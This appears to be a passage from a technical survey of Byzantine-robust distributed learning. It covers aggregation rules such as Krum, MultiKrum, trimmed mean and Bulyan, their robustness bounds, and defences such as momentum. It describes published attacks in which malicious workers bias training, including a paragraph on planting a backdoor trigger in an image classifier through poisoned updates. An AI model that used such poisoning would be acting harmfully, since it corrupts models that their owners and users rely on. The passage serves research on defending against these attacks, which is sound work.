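Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues named after a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine Empire, chooses one of the workers' vectors as the update. They first considered choosing the vector with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, but two Byzantine workers can defeat this rule. Suppose the five honest values are again 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 1.6. One Byzantine worker reports 1,000 and the other reports 167.65, which is the mean of all seven values. The mean always has the smallest total squared distance to the values, so the server chooses 167.65.

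The server could also examine every group of n − f vectors and use the group whose members are closest together. This resists distant vectors, but the number of groups quickly becomes too large to check. With 50 workers, of whom ten may be Byzantine, there are more than ten billion groups.

Krum avoids both problems by counting only the distances to each vector's nearest neighbours:

1. For each vector, the server finds the n − f − 2 other vectors closest to it.
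2. It adds up the squared distances to them, which gives the vector's score.
3. It uses the vector with the lowest score as the update.

A Byzantine vector can still be selected, but its score includes too many neighbours for all of them to be Byzantine. It therefore has to be close to some honest vectors to get a low score, and a distant vector from another Byzantine worker can no longer help it get selected.

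The server has to compare every pair of vectors, so Krum takes on the order of n²(d + log n) operations. Blanchard and colleagues proved Krum's guarantee for n > 2f + 2 and left open whether that condition was necessary. Allouah and colleagues count one more neighbour for each vector and prove that this version is (f, κ)-robust with κ = 6(n − f)/(n − 2f) whenever n > 2f.

### The rules on seven values

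Suppose five honest workers report 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 1.6, and two Byzantine workers both report 10. The server's target is the honest mean, 1.18.

| Rule | Result | Distance from 1.18 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.70 | 2.52 |
| Median | 1.30 | 0.12 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.33 | 0.15 |
| Krum | 1.10 | 0.08 |

The geometric median is also 1.3, because there is only one parameter. The trimmed mean discards both 10s and the two smallest values, 0.9 and 1.0, and averages 1.1, 1.3 and 1.6. If the server had set f to 1, it would have discarded only one of the 10s, and the trimmed mean would have been 3.0.

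Krum scores each value by summing the squared distances to its three nearest neighbours. The lowest score is for 1.1, whose nearest neighbours are 1.0, 0.9 and 1.3, giving 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.09. The next lowest is 0.11, for 1.0. The two 10s add nothing to each other's scores, but each needs two more neighbours. The nearest are 1.6 and 1.3, which bring each score to about 146.

The ranking of the rules in the table depends on these numbers. If the Byzantine workers report 1.5 instead of 10, Krum returns 1.5, because their two reports are identical and 1.6 is close by. The median and the trimmed mean both return 1.3. The plain mean returns 1.27, which is closer to 1.18 than the other three results. Robust rules limit the damage from large lies, but they can be less accurate than the mean when the lies are small or absent.

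### When few workers are Byzantine

The lower bound f/(n − 2f) approaches zero as the Byzantine fraction shrinks, so a good rule should become nearly exact. The trimmed mean does this, but the median, the geometric median and Krum do not.

Allouah and colleagues show why with an example in which the honest workers are evenly divided. Suppose that 500 honest workers send −1, another 500 send 1, and a single Byzantine worker also sends 1. The honest mean is 0 and the honest standard deviation is 1. Because 501 of the 1,001 values are 1, the median, the geometric median and Krum all return 1. One worker in 1,001 has therefore moved the update by one standard deviation. By contrast, the trimmed mean discards one value at each end and returns 1/999.

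Allouah and colleagues reduce this error with a preliminary step called nearest neighbour mixing. The server replaces each vector with the average of its n − f nearest neighbours, counting the vector itself as one of them, and then applies the chosen rule to these averages. If the rule had coefficient κ, the combination has a coefficient of at most

8f(κ + 1)/(n − f)

With 100 workers and one possible traitor, mixing lowers the guaranteed coefficient of the geometric median from about 4.1 to 0.4. With ten possible traitors, the coefficient with mixing is 5.4, slightly worse than the 5.1 proved without it. The proof therefore shows a benefit mainly when possible traitors are a small fraction of the workers.

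### MultiKrum and the condition n > 3f

Krum wastes most of the workers' computation, because each update comes from only one of them. MultiKrum instead averages the m vectors with the best scores. Blanchard and colleagues described a version in which the server runs Krum, removes the selected vector and repeats this until it has m vectors, which takes m times as long as Krum. They also suggested calculating the scores once and taking the m vectors with the lowest scores, but they left open whether this faster version was resilient.

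Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, prove that MultiKrum is robust. They report that practitioners already preferred it to Krum, but nobody had proved any robustness guarantee for it. On the seven values with two 10s, MultiKrum with m = 5 averages the five honest values and returns exactly 1.18.

Their analysis uses the robustness coefficient, κ*, which they define as the smallest κ for which a rule is (f, κ)-robust. Equivalently, κ* is the highest ratio of squared error to honest variance that any list of vectors and any choice of honest workers can produce. A rule that is robust for one κ is also robust for every larger value, so a published κ may be much higher than κ*. Each rule has a single κ* for given n and f, although it can be hard to calculate.

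Bareilles and colleagues do not find the exact coefficient of MultiKrum, but they prove an upper bound that holds whenever n is greater than 2f and m is at most n − f. It is (n − f)/(n − 2f) times the smaller of these two numbers:

- (√2 + 1)², which is about 5.83
- ((√(n − 2f) + √(2f))/√m + f/m)²

For small m, the constant 5.83 is smaller than the other expression, so the bound is the same as for Krum, whose previous constant was 6. The other expression falls as m grows. If f is a very small fraction of n, it drops below 5.83 once the server averages more than about 17% of the vectors. The guarantee is best at the largest permitted m, which is n − f.

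With 100 workers, ten of them possibly Byzantine, the coefficient is at most 2.62 for MultiKrum with m = 90 and at most 6.56 for Krum. Bareilles and colleagues also prove lower bounds of 0.5 for MultiKrum and 1.20 for Krum. They cite experiments in which MultiKrum does better, but the two ranges overlap, so the bounds don't prove that its coefficient is smaller.

The lower bound for MultiKrum with m = n − f is 4f/(n − 2f), four times the bound that applies to every rule. Bareilles and colleagues prove it only for n greater than 3f. That is the same condition as in the generals' theorem, but here it comes from one example in the proof. With ten workers and f = 3, the example works as follows:

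1. Three workers send −1, four send 0, and three send a number very slightly below 1.
2. MultiKrum scores each value by its seven nearest neighbours, including itself. A zero has four zeros and three values at a distance of about 1, so its total is about 3. A worker at either end has two companions and four zeros at a distance of about 1, so its total is about 4. The total is slightly lower at the upper end.
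3. MultiKrum therefore averages the four zeros and the three values near 1, which gives about 3/7.
4. If the workers that sent −1 and 0 are the honest ones, their mean is −3/7 and their variance is 12/49. The error is about 6/7, so the squared error is three times the variance.

The calculation requires the zeros to have the lowest scores, which happens only if f < n − 2f, or n > 3f. With four Byzantine workers in ten, the values at the two ends would score lower than the zeros, and MultiKrum would choose different vectors. Bareilles and colleagues attribute the condition n > 3f to their method of proof. MultiKrum remains robust for any n > 2f, because the upper bound still holds.

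For ten workers, the proven bounds on κ* are:

| Rule | f = 2 | f = 3 | f = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any rule, at least | 0.33 | 0.75 | 2 |
| Trimmed mean, at most | 2.7 | 7.9 | 36 |
| MultiKrum with m = n − f, at most | 4.4 | 7.8 | 17.3 |
| Krum, at most | 7.8 | 10.2 | 17.5 |
| Coordinate-wise or geometric median, at most | 7.1 | 12.3 | 36 |

The trimmed mean has the best guarantee when few workers are Byzantine, while Krum and MultiKrum have better ones when nearly half are. These guarantees are upper bounds on the rules' coefficients, so the true coefficients may rank the rules differently. Bareilles and colleagues list finding the true coefficients of the trimmed mean and the two medians as an open problem.

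*From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026) analyses a rule whose guarantee also requires n > 3f. The rule is based on the Huber estimator, which treats nearby vectors much as the mean does but limits the pull of distant ones. Its coefficient is 2f/(n − 3f). With 100 workers and ten possible traitors, this is 0.29, compared with 0.84 for the trimmed mean and a minimum of 0.125 for any rule. The guarantee is therefore particularly good when f is small, but there is none when f reaches a third of n. Here too, the server is trusted and no worker can send conflicting messages.

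### What κ means for training

A robust rule gives the server a gradient with a limited error, and training can make progress with such a gradient. Let g be the average of the honest workers' gradients and R the server's update. Suppose that the variance of the honest gradients is never more than G². Then (f, κ)-robustness ensures that ‖R − g‖² is at most κG². Suppose also that the loss is L-smooth, which means that its gradient changes by at most L times the distance the parameters move. A step of size 1/L then lowers the honest workers' average loss by at least

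(‖g‖² − κG²)/(2L)

As long as ‖g‖² is greater than κG², every step lowers the loss. This can't go on for ever if the loss has a minimum, so the server must eventually reach a model with a small gradient. It can't observe g, however, so Allouah and colleagues have it keep the model at which R was shortest. They prove that, after T steps, the gradient g at this model satisfies

‖g‖² ≤ 4κG² + 4LΔ/T

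where Δ is the difference between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss. The second term disappears as training continues, but the first one remains. If the honest workers all have the same gradient, G is zero, and any rule with a finite κ eventually brings the gradient as close to zero as the server wants. If their gradients differ, a smaller κ gives a better final guarantee.

No algorithm can eliminate the remaining error. Gaucher and colleagues cite a result showing that, in the simplest case, every algorithm can be left with a squared gradient of at least G²f/(4(n − 2f)). For ten workers and f = 2, this lower bound is about 0.08G², while the guarantee for the trimmed mean is 10.7G², 128 times as large. Such results therefore show how the error depends on f and n, but they are little help in predicting its size in a particular run.

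Noise in the workers' gradient estimates adds to this error. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* shows that if each estimate has variance σ², the remaining squared gradient is of the order of κ(σ² + G²). It also proves that ordinary SGD with these rules can't avoid either part, although averaging each worker's gradients over time can remove the part due to noise.

Blanchard and colleagues had found a similar limit in their original analysis of Krum. Their guarantee applies only while the noise in the honest estimates is small relative to the gradient. With ten workers and f = 2, the standard deviation of an estimate must be less than a sixth of the gradient's length. The gradient usually shrinks as the model improves, so the condition eventually fails, and Byzantine workers can use the noise to bias the update. Krum therefore leads the model to a region where the loss is nearly flat, but not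 necessarily to a minimum.

All these guarantees depend on the variance of the honest vectors, summed over the parameters. If a model has a million parameters and the honest values for each have a standard deviation of 0.01, the honest vectors have a total standard deviation of 10. A rule with κ = 1 then allows an error of 10 in the update, which may be longer than the gradient. Gaucher and colleagues note that more elaborate averaging methods can keep the error from growing with the number of parameters.

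## Why can training fail even with an honest majority?

With at least 2f + 1 workers, a robust rule can keep the server's update near the honest average, but how near depends on how much the honest vectors differ. Byzantine workers can still ruin the model by sending false vectors that are no further from the average than the honest ones are. Honest vectors differ because workers draw random samples and hold different kinds of data, and the differences between vectors matter more in a model with millions of parameters.

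### Updates that point the wrong way

An update lowers the loss only if it points in roughly the same direction as the gradient. If the error in the update is larger than the gradient, it can reverse that direction, even when the error is within the bound guaranteed by the aggregation rule. In *Fall of Empires*, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) designed attacks on the median and Krum that exploit this.

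A server that uses the median can move a parameter the wrong way even when most workers are honest. For example, suppose three honest workers report −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two Byzantine workers report −4 and −2. The median of the five values is −0.1, which is inside the honest range but has the opposite sign to the honest average.

When n is exactly 2f + 1, the Byzantine workers can make the median equal the lowest honest value by all reporting very low values. With 25 workers, 12 of them Byzantine, the median is then the lowest of 13 honest values. If the noise is normally distributed, this value is on average 1.67 standard deviations below the true gradient. The update points the wrong way on average whenever the gradient is positive but smaller than 1.67 standard deviations. The gradient shrinks as the model improves but the noise doesn't, so training eventually reaches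 this stage.

Krum ignores such extreme values, but it can fail when false values are close to the honest ones. Suppose six honest workers report 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, which average 0.22, and three Byzantine workers all report −0.1. Krum scores each value by summing its squared distances to its four nearest neighbours, then selects the value with the lowest score. For −0.1, two of these neighbours are identical copies and the others are 0 and 0.02, so the score is 0.0244. The best honest score is 0.0304, for the value 0, so Krum selects −0.1.

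Xie and colleagues tested both attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with 25 workers. The Byzantine workers sent the honest average multiplied by −ε. With 12 Byzantine workers, the median failed for every positive ε they tried, and training stalled even when ε was 0. With 11, Krum failed when ε was small, and even when it was 1, but withstood the attack when ε was large. Blanchard and colleagues' own experiments had not exposed this problem because their attackers sent a greatly scaled-up opposite vector.

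### A shift of one standard deviation

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) describes an attack in which the malicious workers estimate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the honest workers' values for each parameter, then all send μ + zσ, where z is a small number. They can make these estimates from their own data, without seeing what the honest workers send, and the values they send don't have to oppose the gradient.

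The attackers choose z so that a few honest workers are likely to be further from the mean than the attackers are. With 50 workers, 24 of them Byzantine, the attackers' value becomes the median if two honest workers are beyond it. Baruch and colleagues put the largest suitable z at 1.75, the point that 4% of a normal distribution exceeds. They get 4% by dividing two by all 50 workers, but only the 26 honest ones can be further out by chance. Dividing by 26 instead gives a z of about 1.4.

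The same false vectors can also get past Krum. Suppose a model has d parameters and the honest values for each have standard deviation σ. The squared distance between two honest vectors is then about 2dσ², since both deviate from the mean. A false vector with z = 1 is also about 2dσ² from each honest vector, but its distance from the other false vectors is zero. With 51 workers, ten of them Byzantine, Krum scores each vector by adding up the squared distances to its 39 nearest neighbours. Nine of a false vector's neighbours are copies of it, so its score is about 30 × 2dσ², compared with 39 × 2dσ² for an honest vector.

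Baruch and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a small network of about a million parameters, which reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack. The workers sent updated parameters instead of gradients. A fifth of them were Byzantine and used z = 1. The results for four rules, including Bulyan, which combines Krum with a form of trimming, were:

| Rule | Fall in accuracy | Accuracy left, about |
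|---|---|---|
| Mean | 28% | 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 33% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 29% |
| Krum | 66% | 20% |

The falls must be proportional, because 59.6% cannot fall by 66 percentage points. The figure for Krum also fits another of their tests, in which every worker applied the same shift and the model reached 20.9%. Krum would do about as badly if it chose a false vector in nearly every round.

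The plain mean did best because it dilutes the attack. If a fifth of the workers shift their values by σ, the average moves by only 0.2σ. But a server can't rely on the mean, since one worker can control it by sending a large enough false value. Baruch and colleagues suggest that attackers who don't know the server's rule could use one worker to attack the mean and the rest to make the small shift.

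Smaller shifts can plant a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular input. In one experiment, 12 of 51 workers trained the model to assign any image with a bright square in one corner to class 0, while keeping their parameters close to those of the honest workers. Under the three robust rules, the backdoor worked on at least 99.9% of marked images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on 81% to 95% of those from CIFAR-10. Accuracy on ordinary MNIST images fell only from 96.1% to about 95.3%. With the plain mean, the backdoor worked on 37% of marked MNIST images and 7% of marked CIFAR-10 images, but a stronger version of the attack raised the MNIST figure to 100%.

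### How small errors add up

Honest workers' errors point in random directions, so they partly cancel out over many rounds. After 100 rounds, random errors of size σ per round add up to about 10σ. A Byzantine worker can make errors of the same size that all point in one direction, and these add up to 100σ.

The defences that Baruch and colleagues attacked all treat each round separately, so they can't detect this pattern. Suppose 100 workers are all honest, and each estimate is 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, so the true gradient is 0.1. In a typical round, about ten workers send 1. Now suppose the true gradient is 0, 90 honest workers always send 0, and ten Byzantine workers always send 1. The server receives roughly the same list in both cases. If it uses only this list, it has to return the same value, which is wrong by at least 0.05 in one of the cases, round after round.

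A server that kept records could tell the cases apart, because in one case every worker occasionally sends 1 and in the other the same ten always do. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that any method that ignores which worker sent which vector can be left with a squared error on the order of (f/n)σ², where σ² is now the variance of an honest estimate. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* proves a related limit for training without records. It constructs a rule whose error is always as large as the rule's κ allows and always in the same direction. Over many steps the model drifts, and training ends up minimizing a distorted loss.

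### Worker momentum

Karimireddy and colleagues' remedy, from *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020), is for each worker to average its own gradients over time. In round t, an honest worker computes a gradient gₜ as usual, but sends

mₜ = β mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β) gₜ

where β is a number between 0 and 1. This running average is called momentum. With β = 0.9, the newest gradient has a weight of 0.1, the one before it 0.09, the one before that 0.081, and so on.

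If the model changes slowly, averaging reduces the noise and leaves the gradient almost unchanged. The standard deviation of an honest worker's message falls to about 23% of its original value with β = 0.9 and about 7% with β = 0.99. A false vector must stay within this narrower range to avoid standing out. In the example with 100 workers, β = 0.99 brings the honest messages close to 0.1 in the first case and leaves them at 0 in the second, so the median is nearly right in both.

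This argument works only if the same workers are Byzantine in every round. Chen and colleagues allowed attackers to take over a different set of workers each round. Such attackers could make every worker occasionally send a 1, and the server's records would look the same in both cases.

Momentum also mixes in gradients from older versions of the model, and a larger β makes the average more out of date. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* therefore sets β = 1 − 32γL, where γ is the step size and L bounds how fast the gradient changes, so smaller steps allow longer averages. Over T rounds, with steps proportional to 1/√T, the effect of the noise on the squared gradient falls in proportion to 1/√T. Without momentum, an error of order κσ² remains however long training lasts.

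The paper's experiments separate the effect of noisy gradients from the effect of differences between workers' data. Seventeen honest workers trained a small network on MNIST. When their data were similar but each gradient came from a single image, training with robust rules was much worse than training with the plain mean, and momentum almost closed the gap. When their data were very different but each gradient came from 64 images, momentum barely narrowed the gap. With four Byzantine workers, very different data and noisy gradients, momentum helped against all three attacks tested, including the one from *A Little Is Enough*. It also helped on CIFAR-10, but never closed the gap completely.

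*Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* replaces the fixed limit L on how fast the gradient changes with one that grows with the gradient's length, because in many neural networks the gradient changes faster where it is longer. The server combines the workers' momentum vectors with a robust rule, but uses only the direction of the result and chooses its own step length, so a very long vector can't cause an equally long step. After K steps, the length of the shortest gradient reached is at most a fixed error plus a term that falls as K to the power −1/4. The fixed error depends on κ and the differences between the workers' data.

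In the paper's MNIST experiment, each of the 20 workers held images of only one or two digits, and three of the workers were Byzantine. The paper reports that the method was more robust than ordinary momentum training across several attacks and rules.

### One bad parameter among a million

Rules such as Krum score a vector by its overall distance from the others, so a large error in a single parameter can go undetected. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault pointed this out in 2018, according to Baruch and colleagues.

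If a model has d parameters and the honest workers' noise has standard deviation σ in each, the squared distance between two honest vectors is about 2dσ². A Byzantine worker can send the honest mean with σ√d added to one parameter. The squared distance from this false vector to an honest one is also about 2dσ², of which dσ² comes from the honest worker's noise and dσ² from the false parameter. The false vector is therefore about as close to the honest vectors as they are to one another. In a model with a million parameters, one parameter can be wrong by 1,000 standard deviations in this way.

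The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean handle each parameter separately, so they wouldn't allow the large error in a single parameter that can get past Krum. But they can allow a small error in every parameter at once. An error of σ in each of d parameters has a total length of σ√d, which is as large as the single error that Krum allows.

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault proposed Bulyan to prevent large errors in single parameters. *FedGraM* (2025), a paper on another defence, describes the two stages:

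1. The server applies a rule such as Krum repeatedly, each time setting aside the vector it selects, until it has n − 2f vectors.
2. For each parameter, the server finds the median of the selected vectors' values and averages the n − 4f values closest to it.

Up to f of the n − 2f vectors that Bulyan selects may be Byzantine. They must be a minority at the second stage, so n − 2f must be greater than 2f. Bulyan requires slightly more, n ≥ 4f + 3, which leaves at least 2f + 3 selected vectors and at least three values to average.

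This protection discards much of what honest workers send. With 51 workers and f = 12, Bulyan selects 27 vectors and averages only three values for each parameter. It also does little against false vectors that differ only slightly from honest ones. If all 12 survive the first stage, their share rises from 24% of the vectors to 44%, which helps explain why Bulyan did worse than the trimmed mean in Baruch and colleagues' experiments.

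### Honest workers with different data

Momentum can't help when honest workers hold different data, because their gradients differ in the same way in every round. An honest worker with unusual data and a Byzantine worker with invented data can then be impossible to tell apart.

This leads to an error that no algorithm can remove. Suppose the model has one parameter x, and worker i's data give it the loss ½(x − aᵢ)², which is lowest at x = aᵢ and has gradient x − aᵢ. Let aᵢ be 0 for n − f workers and c for the other f. As in the proof that κ can't be below f/(n − 2f), the f workers with aᵢ = c may be Byzantine, or they may be honest while f of the workers with aᵢ = 0 are Byzantine. The best model for the honest workers is x = 0 in the first situation and the average of their aᵢ, x = fc/(n − f), in the second.

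In both situations, every worker correctly computes its gradient from the data it claims to have. The server therefore receives exactly the same messages in every round, and keeping records doesn't help. Whatever x it chooses is at least fc/(2(n − f)) from one of the two best values, and in this example that distance is also the length of the honest gradient. The variance of the honest gradients is G² = f(n − 2f)c²/(n − f)² in the second situation and zero in the first. Expressed in terms of G², the squared gradient is at least

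G²f/(4(n − 2f))

Gaucher and colleagues cite this limit for the simplest case. With ten workers, f = 2 and c = 1, the two best values are 0 and 0.25, so the server's error must be at least 0.125 in one of the two situations.

### A breakdown point below one half

The calculation assumes that the variance of the honest gradients never exceeds a fixed G². This often fails even when the model is a straight line fitted to points. If one worker's gradient is x and another's is 3x, the difference between them grows with x. Researchers therefore often use a looser assumption, that at every model

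variance of the honest gradients ≤ G² + B²‖g‖²

where g is their average and B measures how much the differences grow with it. If G is 0 and B is 1, the honest gradients can differ from g by as much as g's own length (in root mean square).

In 2023, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues proved that under this assumption no algorithm can give any guarantee unless f/n is below 1/(2 + B²), as Gaucher and colleagues report. This fraction is the breakdown point. When B is 0 it is one half, and it falls as B rises:

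- For B = 1 it is 1/3, so 100 workers can include at most 33 Byzantine ones.
- For B = 3 it is 1/11, so 100 workers can include at most nine.

(The generals' limit of one third has a different cause, and the match at B = 1 is a coincidence.)

A simple case shows where the formula comes from. Suppose n − 2f honest workers have data that don't depend on x, so their gradients are always zero. Another f honest workers have data that favour x = c, and f Byzantine workers claim to have data that favour x = −c. The average honest gradient is f(x − c)/(n − f), and the variance of the honest gradients is (n − 2f)/f times the square of that average. The assumption therefore holds with G = 0 and B² = (n − 2f)/f, or equivalently f/n = 1/(2 + B²). Although most workers are honest, the server can't determine whether c or −c is right, because f workers support each value and the rest have no evidence either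 way. The attackers can also make c as large as they like.

Below the breakdown point, the squared gradient that no algorithm can rule out is

G²f/(4(n − (2 + B²)f))

With 100 workers and f = 10, this is about 0.03G² when B is 0 and 0.06G² when B is 2. It grows without limit as B² approaches 8.

### How close known methods come

The guarantees for existing methods usually hold only if κB² is less than 1, so a less accurate rule tolerates less variation between workers. With 100 workers and f = 10, the trimmed mean's κ of 0.84 allows B² up to about 1.2. The rule based on the Huber estimator has a κ of 0.29, which allows B² up to about 3.5. Both bounds are well below the theoretical limit of 8.

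*Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* proves that robust training with momentum reduces the squared gradient to the order of κG²/(1 − κB²). Without momentum, the noise adds an error of the order of κσ²/(1 − κB²). It also proves that neither bound can be improved for (f, κ)-robust rules in general, but the proofs use a rule designed to make the worst errors that κ allows, so a particular rule may do better. In the paper's simulations of such a worst-case rule, with κ set to 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, the final error grew with B², and a larger κ reduced the range of B² in which training worked at all.

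Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression*, study where B comes from in linear regression, in which a model predicts an output as a weighted sum of inputs. In their setting, each honest worker has its own true weights, but all the workers' inputs vary in the same way. The workers' exact gradients then differ by amounts that depend only on their true weights, whatever the model's current weights are. The part of the difference that grows with the average gradient arises because each worker sees only a limited sample. B² is therefore roughly proportional to 1/τ, where τ is the number of new examples each worker uses per round.

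A large enough τ makes κB² small for any fixed κ, so Toso and colleagues don't need κB² < 1 as a separate condition, only an honest majority and enough data. They prove a similar result for some nonlinear models. These results are consistent with the breakdown point because their assumption about the inputs excludes cases like the one in which most honest workers have no evidence. Their analysis also requires new examples in every round, whereas many real workers reuse a fixed dataset. Increasing τ does not remove an error proportional to κ and to the differences between the workers' true weights.

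### Bucketing and mixing

Bucketing makes the honest vectors more alike before the server applies a robust rule. The server randomly divides the vectors into groups of s, averages each group and applies the rule to the averages. Suppose half of the honest workers send −1 and half send 1. The median of their values is likely to be −1 or 1. With s = 2, about half of the pairs contain one of each value and average 0, so the median of the averages is about 0, which is the honest mean.

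A single Byzantine worker can spoil the average of its group. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) note in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* that averaging workers' updates in pairs can therefore lower a rule's breakdown point from one half to one quarter. With 20 workers, five Byzantine ones can spoil five of the ten pairs.

Allouah and colleagues' nearest neighbour mixing groups vectors by closeness instead of at random, so a distant false vector affects few of the averages. According to a condition cited by Wang and colleagues, it improves a rule's proven guarantee only when the fraction of Byzantine workers, f/n, is below κ/(8 + 9κ), which is less than one ninth for any κ.

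Wang and colleagues also examine centred clipping, which is equivalent to the Huber estimator. It starts from an estimate of the centre and limits how far each vector can move it to a fixed distance. They show that Byzantine workers can still shift the result if they all push in the same direction, and that this error grows with the differences between honest workers. In one example, ten honest workers sent points scattered around (0, 0) and nine Byzantine workers sent points near (10, 10). The estimate moved away from the honest average even when it started there.

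Their alternative gives no weight to vectors beyond a cut-off distance, and in the same example it settled on the honest average. They report that it did better than competing rules in most of their tests on three image datasets. However, such a rule also gives no weight to an honest worker whose vector is beyond the cut-off.

### The cost to minority data

Robust rules can exclude the data of honest minorities even when nobody is Byzantine. Suppose 100 honest workers train a model for a phone keyboard, and ten of them belong to speakers of a minority dialect. For one parameter, these ten send 1 and the other 90 send 0, so the average is 0.1. If the server has to tolerate ten Byzantine workers, these ten could be the Byzantine ones. The honest values would then all be 0, so any (f, κ)-robust rule has to return 0, and the dialect data has no effect on this parameter.

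*Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* cites Yang and colleagues (2025) for a general form of this result. When all workers are honest, the squared error of a robust rule can be at least f/(n − f) times the variance of their vectors. In the keyboard example, the squared error is 0.01 and the variance is 0.09, so their ratio is exactly f/(n − f).

A defender of robust rules can answer that the mean is worse, since it would give ten liars as much influence as ten honest speakers, or much more if the liars sent larger numbers. How much influence the minority loses also depends on how many liars the server is set to tolerate. With f = 2, the trimmed mean discards only two of the ten 1s and returns 0.083. With bucketing in groups of ten, a typical group contains one speaker of the dialect and averages 0.1, so the median is usually about 0.1. Both settings give the minority more influence, but the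 trimmed mean is then guaranteed to withstand only two Byzantine workers and bucketing only four, fewer than the ten members of the minority.

Some of the error has nothing to do with Byzantine workers. Toso and colleagues point out that when honest workers have different true weights, a single shared model can't fit them all, even if the server uses the plain mean.

To protect a small group without trusting every small group, the server needs information beyond the workers' vectors. It could score updates on its own data, as Gauntlet does, but this would help only if the data included the dialect. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* notes that servers often have no clean data.

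## What limit applies when no server is trusted?

Without a trusted server, machines that train a model together need to number at least 3f + 1 to tolerate f Byzantine machines among them. This limit holds in any asynchronous network, and also in a synchronous one unless the machines sign their messages. With a trusted server, the requirement is only 2f + 1, because the server sends every worker the same model. When each peer keeps its own copy of the model, a Byzantine peer can send different vectors to different receivers, so the peers need to achieve agreement (condition A) as well as robustness (condition B).

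### How one liar keeps honest peers apart

Suppose four peers train a model with one parameter, and one of them is Byzantine. The honest peers A, B and C hold the values 0, 1 and 2. Everyone sends a value to everyone else, and each honest peer takes the trimmed mean with f = 1, so it discards the largest and smallest of its four values and averages the other two. The Byzantine peer can use its message in two ways:

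- It can send 3 to everyone. All the honest peers then hold the list 0, 1, 2, 3 and compute 1.5. They agree, but the liar has moved their average from 1 to 1.5.
- It can send −1 to A, 1 to B and 3 to C. They then compute 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Their average is still 1, but they disagree.

Every result is within the honest range, so the trimmed mean protects each peer separately. The peers can reduce their disagreement by repeating the exchange with their new values. The liar can keep A and C apart again, but the gap between them halves each time, from 2 to 1, then to 0.5.

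With three peers, one of them dishonest, repeating the exchange doesn't bring the two honest peers closer to agreement. The trimmed mean keeps only the middle of three values. Suppose the honest peers hold 0 and 1, and the dishonest peer sends 0 to the first and 1 to the second. The first then has 0, 0 and 1, and the second has 0, 1 and 1, so each keeps its own value in every round.

Disagreement among the peers matters because each one computes its gradient at its own copy of the model. A gradient computed at one model may be irrelevant to another, as El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues point out in *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle (Decentralized, Byzantine, Heterogeneous, Asynchronous and Nonconvex Learning)* (2020). Averaging the peers' models doesn't always fix this, because the average of two good neural networks may be a bad one.

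### Approximate agreement on vectors

Danny Dolev and four co-authors defined a suitable goal for single numbers in *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1986). The honest machines must end with values that are close together and within the range of the honest inputs. This is possible even in an asynchronous network, where the Fischer–Lynch–Paterson theorem rules out a deterministic protocol for exact agreement but not one that brings the values closer together. In 2004 Abraham, Amit and Dolev achieved approximate agreement in such a network with 3f + 1 machines, the minimum.

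For vectors, the usual counterpart of the range is the convex hull, which contains every weighted average of the honest vectors. For example, the hull of three points in a plane is the triangle they form. If the outputs must stay inside the hull, the number of machines needed, n, depends on the number of parameters, d. In an asynchronous network, n must be greater than (d + 2)f.

For example, suppose a peer in two dimensions has received three vectors that form a triangle, and one of them may be false. Whichever one is false, the convex hull of the honest vectors is the edge between the other two. No point lies on all three edges, so the peer has no safe choice. With a fourth vector, a safe point always exists. In d dimensions, a peer needs (d + 1)f + 1 vectors to be sure of a safe point. It can only count on receiving n − f, because the f Byzantine machines may send nothing, so n must be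 at least (d + 2)f + 1.

For a model with a billion parameters, tolerating a single Byzantine machine would therefore take 1,000,000,003 machines. The computation would be even less feasible. The method that El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite for this problem takes on the order of nᵈ operations per machine in each round, here a number with about nine billion digits.

The trimmed mean and the median avoid this dependence on d because they don't guarantee a result inside the hull. For example, the median of (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) is (0, 0, 0), which is outside the triangle they form.

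### Averaging agreement

El-Mhamdi and colleagues drop the hull and require only that the outputs stay near the honest average. They call this task averaging agreement. Let Δ be the diameter of the honest inputs, meaning the largest distance between any two of them. A deterministic protocol solves the task with constant C if, for every whole number N that the peers may choose:

- the diameter of the honest outputs is at most Δ/2ᴺ, and
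- the average of the honest outputs is at most CΔ from the average of the honest inputs.

For a protocol that makes random choices, the squares of these distances must satisfy the squared bounds on average. The first requirement is an approximate form of condition A, and the second is a form of condition B. C measures how far the Byzantine machines can move the result. In the example with four peers, Δ is 2 and the Byzantine peer that sent 3 to everyone moved the average by 0.5, so C must be at least 0.25 for that protocol.

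The setting is close to the worst case. The network is asynchronous, and the attacker can delay any message, though not forever. Each peer knows who sent the messages it receives but can't prove it to others. The peers may hold different data, and the loss can have the complicated shape typical of neural networks.

### Why learning is as hard as averaging

El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that averaging agreement is equivalent to collaborative learning, in which peers train a model together to minimize the average of the honest peers' losses. Let K be the largest difference between two honest peers' exact gradients at the same model, which measures how much their data differ. For any δ greater than 0, a method that solves collaborative learning with constant C must bring the honest peers' models within about δ of one another. At the average of these models, the gradient of the average loss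 must have length at most about (1 + δ)CK.

One half of the proof turns any protocol for averaging agreement into a training method with the same C. All peers start from the same model. In round t, they do the following:

1. Each peer estimates the gradient at its own model.
2. The peers run averaging agreement on their gradients, with N large enough to make the diameter at least t times smaller.
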